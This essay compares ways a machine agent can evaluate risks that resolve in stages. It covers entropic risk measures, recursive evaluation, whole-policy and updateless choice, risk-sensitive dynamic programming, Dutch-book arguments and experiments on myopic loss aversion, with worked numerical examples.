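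The condition on sure amounts comes from banking. Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, interpret a risk measure as the smallest amount of capital that would make a position acceptable. A bank that already holds 100 in cash needs 100 less. They note that the condition is the only one of their defining properties that doesn't come from classical utility theory. A designer whose machine doesn't set capital reserves would therefore need another reason to adopt it.

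With γ = 1, the prize of 1 that depends on a fair bit is worth −ln((1 + e⁻¹)/2), or about 0.380. It is worth the same when the majority of three coins decides the bit. If the first two coins disagree, the position is worth 0.380. After a first head, the agent therefore has an even chance of 1 or 0.380, worth 0.643. After a first tail, it has an even chance of 0.380 or 0, worth 0.172. Before the first toss, it has an even chance of 0.643 or 0.172, which is worth 0.380. The same holds for any number of coins. Under Gul's rule with b = 1, however, the value fell from 0.333 with one coin to 0.145 with nine.

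Entropic evaluation doesn't need the scaling that Gul's rule needed when stages became short. It values a normally distributed payoff with variance 1 at γ/2 below its mean, whether the machine looks once or a thousand times.

Kupper and Schachermayer also point out that, for the entropic agent, the values of independent risks add up. Two independent fair bits, each paying 1, are together worth 0.760 to this agent. Under Gul's rule with b = 1, the pair is worth 0.8 if both bits arrive together and 0.667 if they arrive one after the other.

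Many popular risk measures fail the theorem's conditions. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (Santos, Righi and Horta, 2024) discusses measures, such as average value at risk, for which the combined risk of two assets is the sum of their separate risks whenever both rise and fall with a common underlying asset. Entropic measures lack this property, except for the plain average and the worst case. A designer who applies average value at risk once to the final probabilities therefore loses time consistency, and one who nests it across stages makes the value depend on the stages.

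### Two periods are enough

The original proof uses an infinite sequence of dates and approximates each payoff by stopping a random walk. Beiglböck and colleagues prove that two periods are enough, so the theorem forces the entropic formula even on an agent that revalues its position at a single intermediate date.

Their proof begins with a risk that is independent of the first stage. Suppose the agent valued this risk more highly after one first-stage event than after another, equally likely one. Let one position pay the risk minus a fixed amount only after one of these events, and let a second position pay the same only after the other. The two positions have the same final probabilities, so law invariance requires them to have the same value at the start. But for a suitable fixed amount, time consistency and relevance would give them different values. The agent must therefore value the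 risk equally after every first-stage event.

The agent can therefore replace each branch of a compound lottery with its certainty equivalent without changing the value of the final distribution. A theorem by Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti shows that, unless the agent looks only at the worst case, the value comes from averaging some utility function *u* and converting the average back into money. Under the condition on sure amounts, adding an amount *m* to every prize can only rescale and shift the utilities, so *u*(*x* + *m*) = *a*(*m*)*u*(*x*) + *b*(*m*). Adding *m* and then *n* must have the same effect as adding *m* + *n*, so *a*(*m* + *n*) = *a*(*m*)*a*(*n*). The only continuous solutions make *u* linear or exponential.

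Treating everything after the first date as one stage reduces a longer problem to this case. The proof holds whether or not the agent dislikes risk.

One option is to require less consistency. The weakest conditions that Acciaio and Penner describe require only that the agent accept a position today if it would accept it in every case tomorrow, and likewise for rejection. Gul's rule with linear utility meets these conditions when the agent applies it once to the final probabilities. With b = 1, the agent accepts a position if the expected gain is at least twice the expected loss, and if that holds after every possible first-stage result, it also holds at the start. But the agent in the running example would still plan to gamble for 4000 and then take the sure 3000, because the weaker conditions only compare each position with zero, not two acceptable positions with each other.

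### Which objectives a planner can optimize exactly

Researchers in reinforcement learning have found a closely matching result. The field's standard planning method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last step and chooses the best action in each state. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) asked which objectives this method can optimize exactly when the number of steps is finite and later rewards count in full. They let the planner keep the whole probability distribution of future reward for every action.

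They proved that any such objective must have two properties. The first is independence, because a state's value mixes the distributions of the states that may follow it. The second is that adding the same sure reward to two futures never reverses their ranking, because the planner chooses an action without knowing how much reward the machine has already collected. Among continuous objectives, only the average and exponential utility have both properties. For exponential utility, the recursion is

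*V*(*s*) = max*a* {−(1/γ) ln E[exp(−γ(*r* + *V*(*s*′)))]},

where *a* is the action, *r* the next reward and *s*′ the next state. The worst case, which Kupper and Schachermayer allow, drops out here because it isn't continuous.

The second property rules out most expected utilities. Suppose a machine with square-root utility has earned 100 and must choose between a sure 0.3 and a 50% chance at the prize of 1. Counting the 100, the gamble is worth about as much as a sure 0.499, so the machine should take the gamble. A planner with the same utility that looks only at future reward values the gamble at 0.25 and takes the sure 0.3.

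The machine can avoid this mistake by keeping a running record of its past reward. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add this record, which they call stock, to the machine's state. Dynamic programming can then optimize any expected utility in finite problems without discounting. They also trained an agent on the video game Pong and used the initial stock to set its target score. The same trained agent could reach various scores within a range. Marthe and colleagues caution that such a record makes the algorithms require much more computation.

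With stock, the planner can optimize some objectives outside expected utility. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that, in finite undiscounted problems, the objective only has to satisfy a weak form of independence. If every branch of one mixture is at least as good as the matching branch of another, the first mixture must be at least as good overall. The worst-case objective satisfies this condition when rewards are bounded. Gul's rule doesn't, as its reversal between the sure 3000 and the 25% chance of 3000 shows. Ávila Pires and colleagues leave open whether the method can optimize any objective outside expected utility in discounted problems with no last step.

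Even with exponential utility, discounting makes the value of the prize depend on when the coin lands. Suppose γ = 1, the prize on the fair bit arrives at the second date, and the machine multiplies values by 0.9 for each date of delay. If the coin lands at the second date, a recursion with a fixed γ values the prize at 0.9 × 0.380, or 0.342, at the first date. If the coin lands at the first date, the machine faces an even chance of 0.9 and 0, worth 0.352. To remove the difference, the machine must lower γ to 0.9 at the second date, and by a further 10% at each date after that.

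The best policy may then have to change over time even if the environment doesn't, as *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) reports that research on the discounted case is relatively limited, and that its authors knew of no earlier dynamic-programming method for finding the best fixed policy. The problem is simpler without discounting. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) states that, for any finite number of steps, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the step number.

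### What the agent gives up

An agent with entropic values satisfies independence, so it can't make the choices that recursive evaluation was meant to protect. The table shows the results of applying two coefficients to the lotteries that Kahneman and Tversky used.

| γ | Sure 3000 | 80% chance of 4000 | 25% chance of 3000 | 20% chance of 4000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3000 | 2354 | 432 | 380 |
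| 0.0001 | 3000 | 3062 | 670 | 682 |

In both questions, the more cautious agent chooses 3000 and the bolder one chooses 4000. No coefficient produces the common human pattern of taking the sure 3000 and then the 20% chance of 4000. This limitation matters most if the machine chooses for people who have that pattern and endorse it on reflection, and it doesn't matter to a designer who regards the pattern as a mistake.

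Another drawback of exponential utility is that it ignores the agent's wealth. With γ = 0.0005, an even chance of winning any prize, however large, is never worth more than ln 2 / γ, or 1386. The agent would take a sure 1400 over an even chance of a billion, whether it started with nothing or a billion. A smaller γ raises the limit but makes the agent nearly indifferent to small risks.

This second drawback comes from the condition on sure amounts and can be avoided by dropping it. Kupper and Schachermayer's first theorem shows that an agent without that condition can use any continuous, increasing utility function. With square-root utility, for example, the agent becomes less cautious about a given bet as it grows richer, and its values still don't depend on the stages, but it has to keep track of its wealth. Dropping the condition doesn't bring back the Allais pattern, because reduction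 and consistency themselves rule it out.

### Whether final probabilities describe a risk fully

Beiglböck and colleagues object that final probabilities leave out too much about a risk that unfolds over time. If two tickets have the same prize and odds, but one depends on a draw today and the other on a draw tomorrow, law invariance requires them to have the same value this morning. Beiglböck and colleagues argue that Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem leaves so few valuations because it ignores timing from the start, whereas adapted law invariance takes timing into account and allows many more.

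The dispute is over early news that the agent can't use. Expected utility already accounts for early news that helps the agent plan, since such news changes the final probabilities it can achieve. For example, if an agent with γ = 1 earns 1 for correctly guessing a coin toss, the opportunity is worth 1 if it sees the coin before guessing and 0.380 if it doesn't.

The evidence on how people treat such news is mixed. Kubler and colleagues cite an experiment by Meissner and Pfeiffer in which roughly 40% of subjects were indifferent to when risk resolved, so many people do seem to care. But the amounts that subjects would pay for early resolution correlated negatively with the predictions of a standard recursive model. Kubler and colleagues also cite a calculation by Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki that consumers in one well-known financial model would give up about 30% of their lifetime consumption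 to learn everything early, which seems far too much for information they could not use.

A designer who accepts reduction can still make an agent's preferences depend on what happens along the way by including it in the prizes. If a robot's battery must never fall below 10%, a run that breaks this rule can count as a worse outcome than one that doesn't, even if both deliver the parcel. But if the designer also counted "learned the result gradually" as part of the prize, the agent would satisfy reduction in name only, and the designer would again have to decide what counts as gradual.

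### Indifference to timing on a restricted set of choices

The theorems above require an agent to be consistent across every possible lottery. Kubler and colleagues study an agent that faces only a consumption and investment problem. It replaces the uncertain consumption at each future date with its certainty equivalent as seen from today, then adds up the discounted utilities of those amounts. The calculation uses only today's probabilities for each date, so the agent doesn't care when the risk resolves. Separate utility functions represent its attitudes to risk and to time.

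In general, such an agent revises its plans. Kubler and colleagues prove that, for standard forms of the two utility functions, it keeps to them if and only if the best portfolio available at each date has the same certainty-equivalent return whatever has happened before. That return may differ between dates. It is enough that the distribution of returns at each date is the same in every possible situation. The agent then saves the same fraction of its wealth and buys the same mix of assets after good news as after bad, so it has no reason to change its plan.

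Under this condition, the agent makes the same consumption and investment choices as a Kreps–Porteus agent with the same two utility functions. The two agents still disagree about lotteries that resolve early or late, but they never face that choice in this kind of problem.

When the condition fails, the welfare loss depends on how readily the agent shifts consumption between dates, which economists measure with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. In simulations with a relative risk aversion of 10, Kubler and colleagues found very small losses for elasticities up to 0.5, losses of about 1% between 0.5 and 0.75, and about 4% at 1.5.

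This approach wouldn't allow the Allais pattern, because the agent still applies expected utility to the consumption at each single date. It also relies on a fact about asset returns, which the designer doesn't control. An investment program might stay within the permitted set of choices for years, but a general-purpose agent could leave that set as soon as someone offered it a lottery ticket that resolved in two draws.

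## Evaluating the whole policy once

An agent can keep the Allais pattern and still give a lottery the same value however it is divided into stages, provided the agent values its position only once. A complete policy specifies an action for every piece of news that might arrive. Under whole-policy evaluation, the agent starts by applying its one-step rule to the probabilities of the final outcomes under each complete policy, then follows the best policy. Later news determines which part of the policy applies, but the agent doesn't value its position again.

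### The case for keeping to the plan

This approach doesn't restrict how the agent ranks one-stage lotteries, so a designer can use Gul's rule or almost any other. It also removes the aversion to free information. The recursive agent with a ticket on a prime number would pay to skip the free preliminary screen. Under whole-policy evaluation, however, the screen doesn't change the final probabilities, so it doesn't change the ticket's value. If each run of the exact test costs something, the agent uses the screen.

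Kendiukhov (2026), in *On The Independence Axiom*, defends this approach using a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it is both dynamically consistent and consequentialist. Consequentialist here means that the agent's choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. (Recursive evaluation has both properties and still violates independence, because it gives up reduction, which Hammond assumes.) Kendiukhov points out that consistency is enough to keep an agent to its plans. An agent can therefore give up consequentialism and violate independence without ever reversing a decision.

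The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this option in 1990 and called it resolute choice. A resolute agent evaluates the whole decision tree, commits to the best plan and carries it out, even if another action would look better when the time comes to act. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want at that point and chooses only among plans it expects to follow. In the choice between a sure 3000 and a gamble for 4000, a sophisticated agent that accepts reduction would pay about 16 in advance for a device that forced it to gamble, while a resolute agent would gamble without the device.

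Updateless decision theory (UDT) extends the idea to agents that never explicitly made a plan. After each observation, the agent takes the action that the best overall policy assigns to that observation, judging policies by the probabilities it had before it observed anything. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) present policy selection as one of two insights that point towards a decision procedure suitable for artificial systems to approximate.

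In counterfactual mugging, a standard test case, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the machine for 100. On heads, it pays the machine 1000, but only if it predicts that the machine would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 450 on average, so an updateless machine pays. A machine that updates on seeing tails faces a certain loss of 100 and refuses, so it would have received nothing on heads.

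This machine maximizes expected utility over policies, so, as a commenter on Kendiukhov's essay pointed out, updatelessness doesn't by itself require an agent to violate independence. But it does make violations easier to defend. Kendiukhov quotes a comment by Scott Garrabrant, first author of *Logical Induction*, who argues that every known argument for utility assumes an agent stops caring about possible worlds once an observation rules them out.

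### A couple choosing between two cities

In an example from 2022, Garrabrant treats a married couple, Alice and Bob, as a single agent. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if those were the only options, they would move to Boston. Then Bob gets an 80% chance of a job in California, which would be much better for him than Boston and about as good as Boston for Alice. They decide to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because the chance of California already benefits Bob so much. This switch violates independence, since the chance of California is the same whether they fall back on Boston or Atlanta.

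Garrabrant's rule averages each person's utility over a plan's possible outcomes and then takes the geometric mean of the two averages. With equal weights, this ranks plans in the same order as multiplying the averages. Suppose Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 6, 4 and 4 to Alice, and 2, 4 and 10 to Bob.

| Plan | Alice's average | Bob's average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 2 | 12 |
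| Boston | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 4.4 | 8.4 | 36.96 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 4 | 8.8 | 35.2 |

With these numbers, the couple picks Atlanta as the fallback whenever the chance of California is above 25%.

Garrabrant argues that a trader can't exploit the couple by offering, once the job has fallen through, to exchange Atlanta for Boston for a penny, because the couple doesn't want to switch. Bob does very well in the possible worlds where they go to California, so he can take a loss in this one. A couple that now compared 16 with 12 would accept the offer, and so pay to undo its own plan. The couple can also follow a plan it never made. If they had accepted the job without discussing a fallback and it vanished overnight, they could work out what they would have decided in advance, and move to Atlanta.

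The example works only if Bob has no efficient way to compensate Alice. One could also restore expected utility by counting "Atlanta after losing the California job" as a different outcome from plain "Atlanta". Kendiukhov objects to this kind of defence because, if relabelling outcomes can reconcile independence with any behaviour, the axiom no longer rules anything out.

### Acting against a present preference

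The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied to Kendiukhov with a dilemma from Johan Gustafsson. If a resolute agent still prefers the other option when the time comes to carry out the plan, it acts against its own preferences. If it has changed its preferences to fit the plan, resolute choice doesn't defend the preferences it started with. Kendiukhov answered that the agent's preference was always about the whole course of events and never changed.

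That answer works better for machines than for people. A person tempted by the sure 3000 has to overcome that preference, whereas a designer can define a machine's objective over complete policies from the outset, so that it has no competing preference to overcome. But two identical machines facing the same options may then act differently because they started at different points.

Other commenters questioned Kendiukhov's main example of a resolute agent, which maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth. Suppose a bet adds 50% to the stake on heads and removes 40% on tails. The average return is 5% a round, but an agent that stakes everything each time will almost surely be ruined in the long run, because one head and one tail multiply its wealth by 0.9. The growth-maximizing agent stakes a quarter of its wealth. The commenters pointed out that an expected-utility agent with logarithmic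 utility, which satisfies independence, does the same. Kendiukhov replied that the two agents differ when gains add up instead of compounding. But any consistent agent keeps to its plan, not just a resolute one, so the compounding case gives no reason to abandon independence.

### Running a policy step by step

An agent can evaluate its whole policy without storing it as an enormous table. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows how to do this one step at a time with conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the paper's example, an agent evaluates policies by the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. It can take a certain loss of 4 or make a move that pays 2 with 90% probability and otherwise leads to a second choice. There it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays 1 with 90% probability and loses 2 otherwise.

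From the start, the worst 10% of cases are exactly those in which the agent reaches the second choice. These cases average 0.7 if it plans to gamble there and 0 if it plans to take the sure amount, so it plans to gamble. But an agent that applies the 10% level afresh at the second choice considers only the loss of 2 and takes the sure 0. Gagne and Dayan call reapplying the level in this way the fixed approach.

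The precommitted approach changes the risk level after each transition. The new level is the share of the remaining outcomes that were in the worst 10% at the start. At the second choice, all the remaining outcomes were in that group, so the level rises from 0.1 to 1.0. The agent then compares the gamble's average, 0.7, with the sure 0, and gambles as planned. A nested agent keeps the level at 0.1 and works backwards, so it plans from the start to take the sure 0.

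Gagne and Dayan also compared the three approaches in a small simulated grid, with a risk level of 0.18. The agent gets a reward of 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left, and −15 for falling off the bottom. Every move can slip downwards, and a move to the right is twice as likely to slip as a move to the left.

| Approach | Level at the second choice | Second choice | Behaviour in the grid |
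|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.1 | Sure 0, against its plan | Heads right, but turns back after slipping |
| Precommitted | 1.0 | Gamble, as planned | Heads right from every square |
| Nested | 0.1 | Sure 0, as planned | Heads left from the start |

The nested agent's choice also depends on how the draws are divided into stages. Gagne and Dayan add a possible loss of 5 that can be reached only through three successive 10% draws after the second choice. The nested agent takes the certain loss of 4 to avoid it, although the chance of losing 5 is only one in ten thousand at the start. If those three draws formed a single stage, the same agent would value the risky move at −0.05 and choose it. The precommitted agent barely reacts to the remote loss, and merging the draws doesn't change its policy.

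Nobody has shown which approach people use. Gagne and Dayan fitted choices from 792 people in a well-known two-step task, but the task was too simple to distinguish between the three approaches.

An agent can apply Gul's rule in a similar way. Let *v* be the value of the best policy at the start. The agent scores each outcome by its difference from *v*, multiplying the difference by 1 + b if the outcome is below *v*, and chooses later actions to maximize the average score. After the start, it behaves exactly like an expected-utility agent, so the law of iterated expectations applies, and the way later uncertainty is divided into stages can't affect how it values a policy. The agent has to remember *v*, like the record of past rewards that Ávila Pires and colleagues call stock.

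### Where the evaluation starts

Both *v* and the precommitted risk level depend on where the evaluation began. In the grid, the precommitted agent heads right even from the bottom row, next to the drop. If it had started in that row with the same level of 0.18, it would have headed left. A commenter on Kendiukhov's essay objects to resolute choice because it requires a special time at which the agent fixes its strategy, and outside toy models there may be no such time.

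The couple's choice can depend on the starting point in the same way. Suppose a fair coin had decided which of the two would get an 80% chance of a job elsewhere, and that Alice's job would have been worth 10 to her and 4 to Bob. Before the toss, the two have equally good prospects. Planning to move to Boston whenever a job falls through gives a product of 40.96, while switching to Atlanta if Bob's job falls through gives 40.92. So if Bob's job falls through, the couple moves to Boston if they evaluate from before the toss, but to Atlanta if they evaluate from after it.

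Whole-policy evaluation replaces the many boundaries between stages with a single one, between what the agent knew when it chose its policy and what it learned later. In a game with a clear beginning, the rules set that boundary. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a player, Alexei, who can hold an entire video game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows everything that follows from the rules of each game it could be, so he can choose a complete policy before the first move.

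A real machine has to do some of its remaining thinking before it can choose a policy. Suppose the machine with the ticket on a prime number learns that a dealer will offer a sure 0.7 for the ticket if the number passes the screen. With b = 1, the ticket is worth 0.667 after a pass, so a machine that chooses its policy after running the screen sells. A machine that chooses before running the screen compares selling after a pass, which is a 5/8 chance of 0.7 and worth 0.318, with keeping the ticket, which is a 1/2 chance of 1 and worth 0.333, so it keeps the ticket. If the screen is part of the program that compares policies, the machine can't choose before running it.

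### Choosing too early or too late

Researchers call the attempt to extend updatelessness to this kind of case "logical updatelessness." This is difficult because a machine becomes more capable as it computes. At the start, it can't work out a response to every mathematical fact it might later establish. It can only choose a program to run, and that program will soon establish facts that the machine couldn't have evaluated when it chose the program.

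Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a compromise that uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. The agent runs the inductor for a small number of steps, f(*n*), and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy. The policy is itself a program, which takes the inductor's state after the full *n* steps and outputs an action. Later computations can therefore inform the action without changing the policy.

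Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. If the inductor can't compute the digit within f(*n*) steps, the agent chooses to pay, as it would before an ordinary toss. If it can, the choice comes too late because the agent already knows the outcome. When f grows more slowly, the agent knows fewer digits at the time it chooses, but its other beliefs are also cruder and its policies take longer to become sensible. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it depends on choosing f carefully but gives no guidance on how to do so.

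Richard Ngo suggested in a comment that the agent could use an even earlier state of the inductor to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, replied that extra layers add protection against learning too much, but the first decision is then made by an even less informed state. Soto considers the problem unsolvable in general, because a machine would already have to know which information to take into account.

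In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski is more doubtful about the whole project. Thinking longer is a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid. A logical inductor's early beliefs can also be poor, and the method can work well only if those beliefs at least reflect how poor they are. Other agents also create pressure to choose early, because an agent that commits first can make the others adapt to it. Two updateless agents may therefore race to commit while they still know very little.

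Soto (2024, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*) also thinks a fully satisfactory version of updatelessness is unlikely to exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that an updateless agent needn't avoid information, because it responds to what it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the past self must still decide which actions should depend on which facts. No rule can settle that independently of the agent's initial beliefs, and agents with different initial beliefs will decide differently.

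A commenter on the same post proposed updating on computations but not on observations, as a natural dividing line. Demski leaned the same way in a 2019 post, but was uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently. Soto replied that the line between computations and observations isn't sharp. The proposal also creates a problem for an agent that uses Gul's rule. Before running the screen, the agent would plan to keep the ticket on the prime number. If the number passed, the agent would update on that result, revalue its policies and sell. The finished computation would again act as a stage, bringing back the reversal that whole-policy evaluation was supposed to prevent.

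### An agent with no natural start

Some agents are meant to learn indefinitely while their tasks and surroundings change. In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) ask what it would mean for such an agent to be averse to risk, and set two requirements. The agent must be able to compute its risk assessments from a finite memory, and new observations and changes in its attitude to risk must keep influencing those assessments forever.

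They argue that neither of the usual approaches meets both requirements. A static measure, which corresponds to whole-policy evaluation, judges the total outcome at a fixed date. If that date is finite, nothing the agent observes afterwards can matter. If it is infinitely far away, the agent needs an infinite memory.

Their argument against nested measures is weaker. They hold that time consistency prevents new observations from changing which of two prospects is riskier. But their formal definition requires only that if one prospect is no riskier than another in every case tomorrow, it is no riskier today. An agent with two tickets, one that pays if a coin lands heads and one that pays if it lands tails, can change its ranking of them when the coin lands and still satisfy this definition. A better objection is that recursive evaluation needs a model of all the later stages, which an agent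 in an unpredictably changing environment won't have.

Rojas and Lee propose measures that the agent can compute accurately from a rolling window of recent experience, without strictly enforcing time consistency. Their main example applies CVaR to the reward at each time step and averages the results over the long run. Under standard assumptions, this average doesn't depend on the agent's starting state. In one simulation, an agent with this objective moved from one state to another as its risk setting changed from neutral to averse. In another, it kept finding the better state as the rewards changed. Both tasks are very simple, but they show a kind of adaptation that permanently fixing the policy might prevent.

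The length of a time step still affects the agent's choices. Suppose each step gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the agent looks at the worst half of cases. The CVaR of each step is 0, so the agent prefers a steady reward of 0.2 per step. If the designer records two steps as one, the combined reward is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The worst half now averages 0.5, more than the 0.4 from the steady reward, so the agent prefers the gamble.

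## Whether re-staging lets someone profit

Under Gul's rule with b = 1, a recursive agent values a 20% chance of 4000 at 381 if two draws settle it and at 444 if one does, so a trader would want to buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. Whether this works more than once depends on who controls the stages. People who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about whether a single trade harms the agent. The worked examples below use this rule with linear utility.

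### One round of the trade

Suppose the agent holds the ticket, and the result will arrive over a network in two packets. The agent values the ticket at 381 on these terms, so when the trader who runs the network offers 382, it sells. The trader then offers the ticket back for 443 and promises to send the result in a single message. The agent values the ticket at 444 on the new terms, so it buys. It now has the same chance of the same prize as before, but 61 less in cash.

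The trader takes no risk, because the agent holds the ticket again when the draw happens. The profit of 61 is slightly less than the gradual resolution premium of 63, because each trade has to leave the agent a small gain. To repeat the round, the trader must split the message into two packets again while the agent holds the ticket.

| Step | Agent's ticket | Agent's net cash | Agent's own valuation | Average payout plus cash |
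|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Two stages | 0 | 381 | 800 |
| Agent sells for 382 | None | 382 | 382 | 382 |
| Agent buys for 443 | One stage | −61 | 383 | 739 |
| Trader splits the message | Two stages | −61 | 320 | 739 |

Each further round costs the agent another 61, because with linear utility its prices don't change as its cash runs down. After 66 rounds the trader has taken 4026, which is more than the ticket could pay.

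### What a repeated loss requires

The trader can profit only if it can split the message without the agent's consent and at a cost below 61. If the agent could refuse, it would demand about 63 to accept the split, and the trader would lose money on every round. A network operator could meet both conditions, because changing the number of packets costs almost nothing and the agent may never have agreed on a number, but a lottery company that holds its draws in public could not.

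For the trader to profit, the agent must also not expect the split. If the agent knows that the trader will split the message again, it expects a two-stage ticket whatever the trader promises, so it values the ticket at 381 and refuses to pay 443. An agent that learned from experience would stop buying after a few rounds.

If the stages are fixed, no trader can leave a recursive agent worse off in every case than if it had never traded, even with offers the agent didn't foresee. Suppose the offers reveal nothing about the draw. The agent accepts a trade only if it doesn't lower its position's current value. Under recursive evaluation, a trade that doesn't lower the value at a later stage can't lower the value at the start either. The final position, judged from the start, is therefore worth at least as much as the original. A position that paid 61 less in every case would be worth less, so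 the agent could never reach it by trading.

An agent that accepts reduction and revalues its position after each draw lacks this protection. Suppose it holds a 25% chance of 3000, which it values at 429. It pays 10 to exchange this for a 20% chance of 4000, which it values at 444. If it reaches the second draw, it values the remaining gamble at 2667 and pays 300 to exchange it for a sure 3000. The agent has then returned to its original 25% chance of 3000, but has paid 10 if it never reached the second draw and 310 if it did. Recursive evaluation prevents this loss but exposes the agent to re-staging.

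Philosophers call a series of trades like this a diachronic Dutch book. Each contract looks fair when the trader offers it, but together they guarantee a loss. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates how large the loss can be for a system that makes predictions. A loss is possible whenever the system values a payoff differently now from how it expects to value it after updating. A trader can take up to *D*/(1 + *D*) of the system's initial wealth, where *D* is the total variation distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between its current predictions and those it expects to have after updating. A system that gives the ticket a 20% chance now, but expects to give it 30% on average later, could lose an eleventh of its wealth.

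The recursive agent does not have the same weakness as long as its stages stay fixed, even though it values the two-stage ticket at 381 now and at an average of 667 after the first draw. Its probabilities are coherent, and the difference comes from its caution, which also separates its buying and selling prices. It would pay only 1/7 for a new ticket with a 25% chance of paying 1, but would charge 0.4 to issue one. This gap protects the agent because a Dutch book requires prices that the agent considers fair.

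The easiest way to run the re-staging cycle is to change only the description of the draw. If a program prices whatever decision tree it receives, the trader can write the same draw as two branches when buying and as one branch when selling. The trader doesn't need to control the network, and knowing when the messages will arrive doesn't protect the agent.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proves a similar result about language models. Suppose a model has learned its training text perfectly and gives a claim a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 in one context and (1 − ρ)/2 in another. A trader who sells a bet on the claim in the first context and buys it back in the second gains ρ whether or not the claim is true. Both answers may accurately reflect what people write in each context, but a user can freely choose the language or format of a question, so that choice is no evidence about the claim.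 The way an engineer draws a decision tree is also no evidence about the lottery, and a designer could have the program convert every tree to a standard form before pricing it.

### Whether a single payment is a loss

A full cycle lowers the agent's valuation from 381 to 320, so the agent has lost by its own standards. The dispute is about the agent that pays 61 once and does get its result in a single message.

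A critic would say that the agent has paid for nothing, because it has 61 less than if it had kept its ticket, whatever the draw. A defender would answer that the agent has bought a way of learning the result that it prefers, and that its valuation has risen from 381 to 383. Someone who pays extra for a direct flight also ends up at the same airport with less money, but gets there in a way they prefer.

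By counting only the payouts, the critic assumes the reduction axiom that the agent rejects. But the defender could use their answer to excuse any preference, unless something explains why the agent should care about the stages.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes, and such an agent will sometimes pay to avoid free information. In 2015 R. A. Briggs objected that agents who violate the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, can follow a strategy that leaves them worse off in every possible state than another available strategy. Buchak replied that these agents are still rational, though she accepted that the objections showed some drawbacks of her theory.

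Buchak's agent applies its rule to final outcomes, so news matters to it only if the news could change what it does. Its defenders can argue that misleading news might lead it to a worse choice. The recursive agent can't be defended this way in this trade, because it has no decision to make between the two packets.

Dillenberger deliberately does not address why people care how uncertainty resolves. Anxiety or disappointment is an obvious explanation for people, but a machine that feels no suspense would need a different one.

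The work of revaluing the ticket after each packet doesn't explain how much the agent would pay to avoid the second packet. If the prize were 4 million instead of 4000, the agent would pay about 63,000, although processing that packet would take no more work than before.

A machine might also act for someone who dislikes gradual news. This is a good reason to combine stages, but the relevant stages are then the ones in which the person receives the news. An investment program could reasonably pay to send its client one report instead of two, but not to merge two packets that the client will never see.

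The feelings that some language models report about outcomes are a weak basis for a preference. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) had models rate how they felt about gains and losses in a simulated stock-trading task. When each outcome had its own prompt, the ratings rose much less than proportionally with the amounts, with exponents of about 0.26 to 0.43, and gains had a stronger effect than losses. When one prompt contained all the outcomes, the ratings were almost proportional to the amounts, with exponents of 0.98 to 0.99, and the difference between gains and losses disappeared. In the one condition where the models' choices varied enough to analyse, a loss counted only 0.7% more than an equal gain.

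The preference most likely comes from the designer's decision to use recursive evaluation to keep the agent's plans consistent. If so, the premium is a side effect, and the agent gets nothing of value for the 61 it pays. The critic has the better case here, except when the agent is serving a person who cares about the stages.

### How people respond to stages and descriptions

Human preferences could still justify the premium in a machine that acts for people, but the evidence for those preferences is less consistent than the theory suggests. In *Myopic loss aversion*, Bellemare, Krause and colleagues (2005) gave 135 students at Tilburg University 70 euro cents in each of nine rounds. The students could bet any part of it, with a one-third chance of winning two and a half times the bet and a two-thirds chance of losing it. The researchers varied how often the students saw results and how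 often they could change their bets.

| Results | Changes to the bet | Average share of money bet |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | Every round | 59.5% |
| Every round | Every three rounds | 61.4% |
| Every three rounds | Every three rounds | 71.1% |

Seeing results less often raised the average bet by almost 10 percentage points, though this effect was weaker in the last three rounds. The chance to change the bet made no significant difference. Bellemare and colleagues also cite an experiment by Thomas Langer and Martin Weber in which subjects reinvested their winnings and seeing results less often had no significant effect.

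Newer evidence points the other way. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2025) reports two large studies that separately varied how often people received information and how often they could revise their investments. People took less risk mainly because they could revise more often. *An experimental analysis of myopic loss aversion* (2014) had already found that the frequency of information contributed only marginally. The overall pattern still seems real, since *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (2025), by Schwaiger and the same co-authors, reproduced it with realistic returns and over 2,000 participants. But the first two papers weaken the case for treating every piece of news as a stage, because for many investors the points at which they can act may matter more.

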